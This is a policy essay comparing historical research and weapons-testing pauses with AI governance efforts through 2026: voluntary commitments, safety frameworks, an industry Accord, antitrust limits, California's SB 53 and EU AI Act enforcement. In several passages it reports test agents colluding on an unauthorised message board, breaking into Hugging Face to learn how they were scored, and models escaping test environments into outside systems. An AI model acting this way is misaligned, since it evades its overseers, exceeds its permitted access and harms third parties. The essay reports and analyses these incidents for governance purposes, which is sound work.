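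Three years later, He Jiankui, a scientist working in China, announced that twins had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and said that another pregnancy was under way. The births became known only because he chose to disclose them. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and now chaired the summit where He spoke, told the audience that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself. Baltimore later wrote that the 2015 statement had "failed to stop a rogue scientist".

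The summit's organisers condemned the experiment but rejected calls for a moratorium. They said it was time to define a responsible pathway towards clinical trials, according to WJCT's *Science Summit Denounces Gene-Edited Babies Claim, But Rejects Moratorium* (2018). A Chinese court sent He to prison in 2019. Cobb reports that the summits, the latest in 2023, eventually opposed editing embryos for pregnancy, and that most countries prohibit it. The norm therefore survived the experiment, but that did not help the children born from it.

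### Nearly three years without American, British or Soviet nuclear tests

By 1958, fallout from nuclear tests had led to large demonstrations, especially in England. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The American suspension was supposed to last a year, but President Eisenhower extended it over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported.

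The test ban negotiators could not agree on inspections. Explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect from abroad, but small underground ones were not. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviets feared inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated the size of their nuclear arsenal.

France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960. The three countries that had joined did not test for another 18 months. Then, on 1 September 1961, less than three weeks after work began on the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union started a long series of tests. Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany. The United States set off a small underground explosion on 15 September, and President Kennedy said that the Soviets had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation".

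A country could therefore keep to the moratorium while preparing to break it. The same problem could arise in a pause on AI training if companies kept buying chips, as in Gan's model of a pause between two countries.

The treaty came in August 1963, almost two years after the moratorium collapsed. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* says public alarm about fallout from the new tests finally forced the negotiations to a conclusion. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but left underground tests legal, which avoided most of the argument about inspections and allowed both sides to keep developing weapons.

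### The open letter that asked AI companies to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked developers in an open letter to pause training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories also wanted governments to create regulators that could track large data centres, and to make companies liable for harm from AI.

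No leading developer paused its work. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to halt the companies' work, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

A year after the open letter was published, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, credited it with starting a global debate. That is probably true, but starting a debate is much easier than achieving what the letter called for. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), by the Internet Governance Project, a critic, points out that three years after the letter, humanity has survived and American unemployment is only 4.3 percent. This is weak evidence about the danger of more capable future systems, but it suggests that the six months proposed for the pause were not decisive. Amodei's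 view that research time is more useful now than in 2023 also suggests this.

The letter failed even though it was aimed at only a handful of companies, so having few actors is not enough to secure a pause. Few biologists were involved in 1974 either, but the people asking for that pause were among those who would have done the experiments. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, noted that AI researchers, by contrast, rarely led the work on AI risk. This difference has since shrunk, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show, but those employees did not stop work themselves.

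### What a single defector can do

| Pause | Who had to hold back | Could outsiders detect a breach? | What a breach could gain | Plan for ending it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small scientific field | Mainly if someone published | Scientific credit | A conference within months | 7 months |
| H5N1, 2012 | A few laboratories | Mainly if someone published | Scientific credit | 60 days, later extended until governments had set conditions | 1 year |
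| US virus funding, 2014 | 21 funded projects | Yes, through grant records | Little, since the money had stopped | A new funding policy | 3 years |
| Genome editing | Any capable clinic | Mainly if someone announced it | Fame, perhaps customers later | Two conditions, with nobody to judge them | He broke it within 3 years |
| Nuclear tests | Three states | Yes, except small underground tests | Better weapons | A treaty | Almost 3 years |
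| Large AI training runs | A few companies | Not reliably before release | A lead in a huge market | Six months or more | It never began |

Only the nuclear moratorium collapsed because of a defector, and it mattered a lot who defected. The United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate the French tests because those tests did not threaten either country's position, but the United States responded within two weeks when Soviet tests threatened its own. He Jiankui's experiment put no pressure on other doctors to copy it, because they lost nothing by holding back.

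If a leading AI developer broke a pause, its rivals would probably resume work too, as the United States resumed nuclear testing after the Soviet Union did in 1961. If a smaller developer broke it, the others might keep to the pause for a while, as the nuclear powers did when France tested in 1960. But France was not about to overtake them, whereas Chinese developers could soon catch up with American ones that had paused alone.

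A pause can also fail to prevent harm if one party breaks it, even when everyone else complies. The consensus on genome editing survived He's experiment, but he had still edited the twins. One careless laboratory could have released a dangerous flu virus while the others waited. The most dangerous uses of AI pose the same weakest-link problem.

### When a pause leads to rules

The recombinant DNA pause and the American funding pause both ended with rules in place. Biologists who wanted to resume their experiments had good reason to accept some restrictions, and NIH could enforce those restrictions because it paid for most of the research. Asilomar's rules therefore had some of the strengths of co-regulation, although Congress never passed a law to back them. The flu researchers of 2012 could end their pause themselves, and did so before the United States finished writing its rules.

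The nuclear case is weaker evidence that pausing helps negotiators. Almost three years without tests did not produce a treaty, and the fallout from the tests that followed may have done more to bring one about. In genome editing, the organisers of the 2018 summit rejected a moratorium in favour of a pathway to trials, treating the moratorium as an alternative to negotiated rules.

Nobody could enforce the pause proposed in the 2023 letter by withholding something from companies that carried on. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no public funder has the power over them that NIH had over biologists. A government could get similar power by requiring a licence for large training runs, and could then keep a pause in place until developers accepted the rules.

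Companies would have reason to worry about how long a pause might last. The 60-day flu pause lasted a year, the funding review ended two years late, and the one-year American suspension of nuclear tests lasted almost three years. Only the recombinant DNA pause ended roughly on time, and its organisers had asked for a conference before anyone stopped work.

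## AI companies' voluntary commitments in the United States

In July 2023, four months after the open letter called for a pause, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House about how they would continue building AI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws and publish what their models could and could not do.

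The White House attached no penalty to these promises and set up no way of checking them. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built such a model could sign without taking on any obligations. When the September group joined, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than each company's own best one.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

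In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, to find out whether the companies had kept their promises. The commitment on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses, became three indicators: whether the company tested its models itself, whether it let outsiders test them, and whether the tests covered the risks listed in the text.

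The researchers then searched for what each of the 16 companies had published about each indicator by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got one point on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent). Apple scored lowest, with four points, and the average was 53 percent. Companies did worst at securing their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Three indicators covered whether a company had security practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limited which staff could reach them. The average score on these indicators was 17 percent, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have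 earned about eight of their possible 15 points between them.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ a lot from what they do. A company can get full marks for publishing a good policy that it ignores, and no marks for guarding its model weights well if it doesn't say so. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, companies promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. Security is also the subject on which they can most easily justify saying nothing, though a company could still say that it has a programme against insider theft without explaining how to get round it.

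So the study shows that, on average, an outsider could not confirm nearly half of a company's promises, though the company may have kept them. That matters for a partnership even if every company behaved well. In a stag hunt, firms need to trust that their rivals will be careful, and a promise that nobody can check does little to create that trust.

The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, and companies that signed early tended to do better than those that signed late. These companies may already have been more careful or better at publishing documents before the commitments. Apple had only five months between signing and the study's cut-off. Some of the low scorers hardly develop models of their own, so the commitment on weights fitted them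 badly. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

Since 2023, most leading developers have also published safety frameworks, which describe the model abilities that would worry them and how they would respond. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Companies generally failed to say how capable a model would have to be before they paused its development.

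In the earlier study, which produced the 53 percent figure, Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had shown that they did what they promised. The later study assessed how good the promises were, so its lower figure does not show a decline. A company could score well in the earlier study by promising very little.

A company can also change its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. By June, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. Critics of the company cited the dropped commitments in an open statement that November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

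The new position resembles that of the conditional cooperators in the public goods experiments, who gave if others gave. It is easier to defend than the old one as a response to holdouts, because a company that stops alone mostly gives up its place to a competitor. But it also means that Anthropic won't act unless someone else does. The old commitment would have been most valuable when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before the public could see whether the company would keep it.

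### How the Hugging Face attack changed the incentives

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when many of them broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scoring them.

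After the break-in at another company, a developer that skimped on safety could no longer tell itself that the harm was hypothetical. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, developers will have to factor in liability for the damage their tests do to others. In the models of AI races, firms race partly because they can ignore that damage.

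Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that models had got beyond their test environments. On the day the companies signed the Accord, as Basu recounts, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The developers therefore shared a reputation problem, much as chemical companies did after Bhopal, which gave them a reason to act together publicly. Responsible Care, the chemical companies' response, did not measurably reduce pollution, so a shared reputation problem does not guarantee that the AI developers' joint response will work.

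The federal government was already alarmed by Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's decision prompted the executive order of June 2026, according to AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). Under the order, developers can let officials examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before launch. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump signed it less than two weeks after calling off a White House ceremony because he had doubts about a similar policy. Participation was voluntary under both the order and the government's response to the summer's attacks.

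### What the Accord asks companies to do

The idea for the Accord seems to have come from one of the companies it covers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that he pitched it at that dinner and then drafted it.

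The text is about a page long and describes four layers of control, but it contains no dates. On 3 December, the six signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives those dates.

| Layer | What it is supposed to do | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from getting into other systems in unintended ways | Announce a timetable by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
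| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Committee of independent board members | Oversee the other three and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

The December dates improve on the 2023 commitments in one respect, which is that compliance will be easier to check. In January, journalists will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have to explain why. To assess the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues had to guess at much vaguer matters, such as whether a company "empowered" its safety teams.

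The audits may achieve less. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies will hire them a month before the standards they are supposed to check are due. More importantly, each company sets its own internal standards, so an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as described even if the standards are easy to meet. Responsible Care had the same weakness, since a chemical company could satisfy the program's codes without cutting pollution. The AI companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would help if those standards were demanding.

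ISO 14001 has a more encouraging record. Although that standard also let companies set their own targets, its certified factories spent less time in violation of the law. But those factories were subject to a law and to inspectors who could catch violations, while the Accord's auditors have no such law or inspectors to support them.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already take some of the four steps in some form or had promised to. Full compliance in January would therefore not mean that the Accord had caused all of it.

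A company's absence from the Accord is also a poor guide to how careful it is. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but both were among the six companies that scored best on the 2023 commitments. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the Accord but had not joined the 2023 commitments. Cohere joined in 2023 but did not sign the Accord. Chinese developers joined neither, and the Accord provides no way to respond if one of them releases a dangerous model.

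Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the "morally binding" Accord, and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort. The Super Intelligence Force met the companies in December. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, so the overseers at least have access to secret intelligence about AI threats. They can call meetings and publish deadlines, but they cannot fine a company that misses a deadline. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement at some length and mentions no consequences.

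Amodei called the commitments only "a start" and told reporters that how to deal with the risks was still under discussion, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated them as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text is compatible with both views, since it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking to self-regulation for now. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

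### What outsiders could confirm at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the Accord requires. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei, and it has let METR see a good deal of internal material. METR's reports are the best available evidence of how much an outsider with access can establish, because METR examined specific claims the company had made.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR said its best guess was that this was correct. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm, and it gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"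 and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR's agreement that the risk is low is a much weaker endorsement than "low risk, confirmed by outside reviewers" would suggest. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and that reason will weaken with every release as Anthropic's models become more capable. The conclusion that risk is low would then depend on the safeguards, and METR could not confirm that they were good enough.

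METR's access let it see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone relying on published documents, as Wang and colleagues had to, would have been too reassured.

The other claim was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

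Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This worry is reasonable when some companies stay out, since a rival that shares nothing can still read what everyone else publishes. But the public is left to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR does not sell the models. It would be a bigger improvement if a second group could check METR's reading of the same evidence, or if a government agency could see the unredacted version.

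Anthropic chose to admit METR and could presumably choose to stop. Companies with more to hide have less reason to invite inspectors, so the firms that most need inspection may be the last to volunteer. The factories that Toffel and Short studied showed a similar pattern, since only those with already clean records clearly improved.

### Slowing down alone

Companies have also begun to delay some of their work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord was signed at the White House. Sam Altman said in a television interview that pacing OpenAI's progress sometimes meant not training a model. According to Basu, he also put off selling shares in the company until it could make "confident safety decisions".

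At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

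Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

The number is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments and finding better methods to use when the big run starts. The delayed model may even be better than the one they would have trained in November. The 14-day wait looks more modest but has a larger effect, because it slows the research itself. Lifland estimates that if it stayed in place throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

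Lifland's estimates are again very uncertain. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for work on security and alignment. If it uses them to fix a flaw that would have let someone steal the model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if every later milestone arrives on schedule. The estimate mainly weakens the case for the delay as a way to give others more time, such as regulators who need to write rules.

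One company's delay also doesn't show what a competitor will do next. Anthropic could wait six weeks because it was leading the field or close to it. If the wait became six months, it could lose customers to competitors, and its board would have to explain the loss to shareholders. The company would therefore like others to agree to wait too, but the law may not allow such an agreement.

### Why companies may not be allowed to pause together

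Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, whatever the justification. One of these is an agreement to limit output, as when rival carmakers agree to make fewer cars.

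Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that an agreed pause would look very much like an agreement to limit output, because competing companies would promise one another not to develop or release new products. A court that saw it that way would not ask whether the products were dangerous.

The companies might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason instead, but safety could still fail as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that its members should refuse to bid competitively because competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its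 case.

A judge may be more sympathetic in a case about frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have never bought anything from the companies. Felstead thinks this argument has some merit, but a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of losing. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, so if a court decided that a pause had cost customers $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government thinks of the pause.

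How risky an agreement is depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If one model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone investigates the danger and resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead considers several ways of setting this up:

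| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have not agreed on anything |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work |
| The companies sign a joint agreement to pause | High, because a court might treat it as illegal in itself |
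| A law orders companies to stop at a certain point | Mostly gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The versions of a pause that carry less antitrust risk are also less useful. Companies will keep to a pause only if they have made firm commitments, can verify one another's behaviour and can punish any that cheat. Each of these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Antitrust law therefore makes it hard for companies to write the kind of contract that, in the participation models, would solve their free-rider problem.

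Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to other kinds of partnership than to a joint pause. An agreement to share accident reports or use the same safety test does not directly reduce what any company can sell, although a common test could cause legal trouble if it kept smaller rivals out of the market. Altman's remark that OpenAI did not need an exemption to work on safety is therefore correct for much safety work, but it does not resolve the antitrust problem for a joint pause.

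Federal agencies could help without new legislation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The agencies could state in new guidance when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. That would reassure companies about lawsuits from the agencies, but it would not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

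Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a law requiring developers to stop when models pass certain thresholds. Developers would then not need to agree among themselves. The law would also cover American companies that had refused to join an agreement, which an antitrust exemption could not do. He does not want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, since they could use it for ordinary collusion. Aidan Gomez's objection to an agreement between a few powerful laboratories is a good reason to take that danger seriously.

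### What state law already does and Congress might add

California has begun to back companies' voluntary commitments with law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

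SB 53 turns part of self-regulation into co-regulation. A company writes its own framework but can now be penalized for breaking it. The law's duties are the same whether or not a company signed anything in Washington, so if Microsoft or Amazon trains a large enough model, it cannot avoid them by staying out of the Accord.

But the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping a commitment to pause. The law also doesn't require an outside audit. Its definition of a critical incident is fairly narrow, and a loss of control over a model counts automatically only if somebody is injured or killed. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified. A $1 million penalty is also very little for a company that invests billions.

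Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would remain in force.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
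|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

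A power to block models would supply most of what the Accord lacks. An auditor's bad report could lead to a model being blocked, and an American company would be subject to that power even if it declined to sign the Accord. Without binding standards, however, the regulator under the FRONTIER Act might struggle to explain to a court why it had blocked one model and not another.

Requiring approval before release would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were still being tested. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing that problem. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the message board, and the liability rule would have given the company a financial reason to look for it before they did. The draft would also deal with the antitrust problem, because the government would be ordering developers to slow down.

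The most ambitious of the three proposals has only one Republican backer. Trump would probably have to sign any such bill, and on the day of the Accord he promised never to stifle AI's growth. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to start. METR found in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would double five times in 18 months, and models that now manage tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours would manage ones that take about five months. The trend may not last that long, but a regulator would have to plan for models very different from those Congress had in mind.

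## The European code of practice backed by law

The European Union already has the kind of regulator that members of Congress have proposed. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information from AI developers, test their models, order changes and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases, it can have a model withdrawn. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

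### How the law and the code fit together

The powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Code of Practice is a voluntary text that tells companies in more detail how to comply with part of the Act. The two work together as follows:

1. The Act gives duties to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops one and offers it in the EU. In most cases, the provider must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.
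2. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test such a model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.
3. A provider can sign the Code and show that it obeys the Act by doing what the Code asks.
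4. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

The arrangement is co-regulation because a company that refuses to sign the Code keeps all its legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells such companies to report their safety measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and to explain why those measures are sufficient. It suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the measures with the Code. A company that rejects the Code could therefore still have to explain every difference from it.

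A company that signs the Code gets less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Under the Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

These benefits are small, but because of the law they don't need to be large. In Barrett's model, an outsider saves the whole cost of the effort, but under the AI Act it saves only the cost of whatever the Code requires beyond the law. Suppose obeying the law costs a company 10, and proving that it obeys costs 1 with the Code and 3 without. Signing then saves the company 2, so it should sign unless it thinks the Code's extra obligations would cost more than 2.

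### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including developers, academics, rights holders and campaign groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. The Commission and a board of EU member states later confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance.

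The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter mainly provides a form for documenting a model. According to the law firm Kennedys, companies promise in the copyright chapter that the programs they use to collect training data from the web will respect machine-readable notices from rights holders. They must also try to stop their models from reproducing protected work. The safety and security chapter requires the few companies with the most advanced models to write a safety framework, follow it, and say who in the company is responsible for each part of managing risk.

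Some 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. In terms of the example above, Meta was saying that the extra obligations would cost it more than 2.

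By September 2026, the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had shrunk to 21 companies, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Some small companies were no longer on it, but the best-known developers remained. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were still absent.

| Company | The Accord | The Code of Practice |
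|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only |
| Meta | Signed | Refused |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |
| Large Chinese developers | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Whether a company stays out depends on the text it is asked to accept. Meta accepted the Accord, which Zuckerberg reportedly drafted, but rejected the Code, which is backed by a regulator. Amazon and Microsoft rejected the Accord but accepted the Code, perhaps because they would have had to obey the AI Act anyway.

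The Act also binds Chinese developers if they offer their models in Europe. But the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets there. It would also have trouble withdrawing an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The law is therefore much easier to enforce against Meta, which earns a lot of money in Europe, than against a foreign developer that gives its models away and has no offices or assets there.

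### The first four months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they keep people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models after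 release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Companies are legally required to answer the Commission's requests. If a company doesn't, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company. The maximum fine for breaking the rules for general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. California's SB 53, by comparison, allows at most $1 million per violation.

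On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By mid-October, the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that had got into three organisations' systems. The office had found the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

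In November, the Commission asked the companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

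The Act may not cover these incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that its powers reach that far. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) may help the Commission, because its signatories accept that evaluation should span a model's entire life cycle. But a voluntary code can't make an activity illegal if the Act exempts it.

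The Act's incident reporting rules have a similar gap. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

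The Commission also has few people to enforce the rules. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. These staff must question companies that employ thousands and release new models several times a year. As of early December, the Commission had announced no fines or recalls under these rules, so nobody yet knows how a company would react to one or whether the courts would uphold it.

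### Whether signing has brought easier treatment

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed all three chapters, yet they are the companies closest to a formal investigation, so signing evidently doesn't protect a company from scrutiny. But they were also responsible for some of the most serious known incidents, so their treatment doesn't show whether the Commission is generally more lenient with signatories.

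Companies with similar incidents would make a better comparison. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google, a signatory, said in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test. Meta, which did not sign, has also disclosed that a model got beyond its test environment. Reports of the Commission's questions about incidents name neither company. If the Commission has questioned neither, it has treated a signatory and a non-signatory alike. However, two companies are a small sample, and their incidents may have differed in ways that mattered.

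Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the August requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Signatories can regularly hold such dialogue in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, so signing may have spared some companies a formal request. Virkkunen did not say which companies received one.

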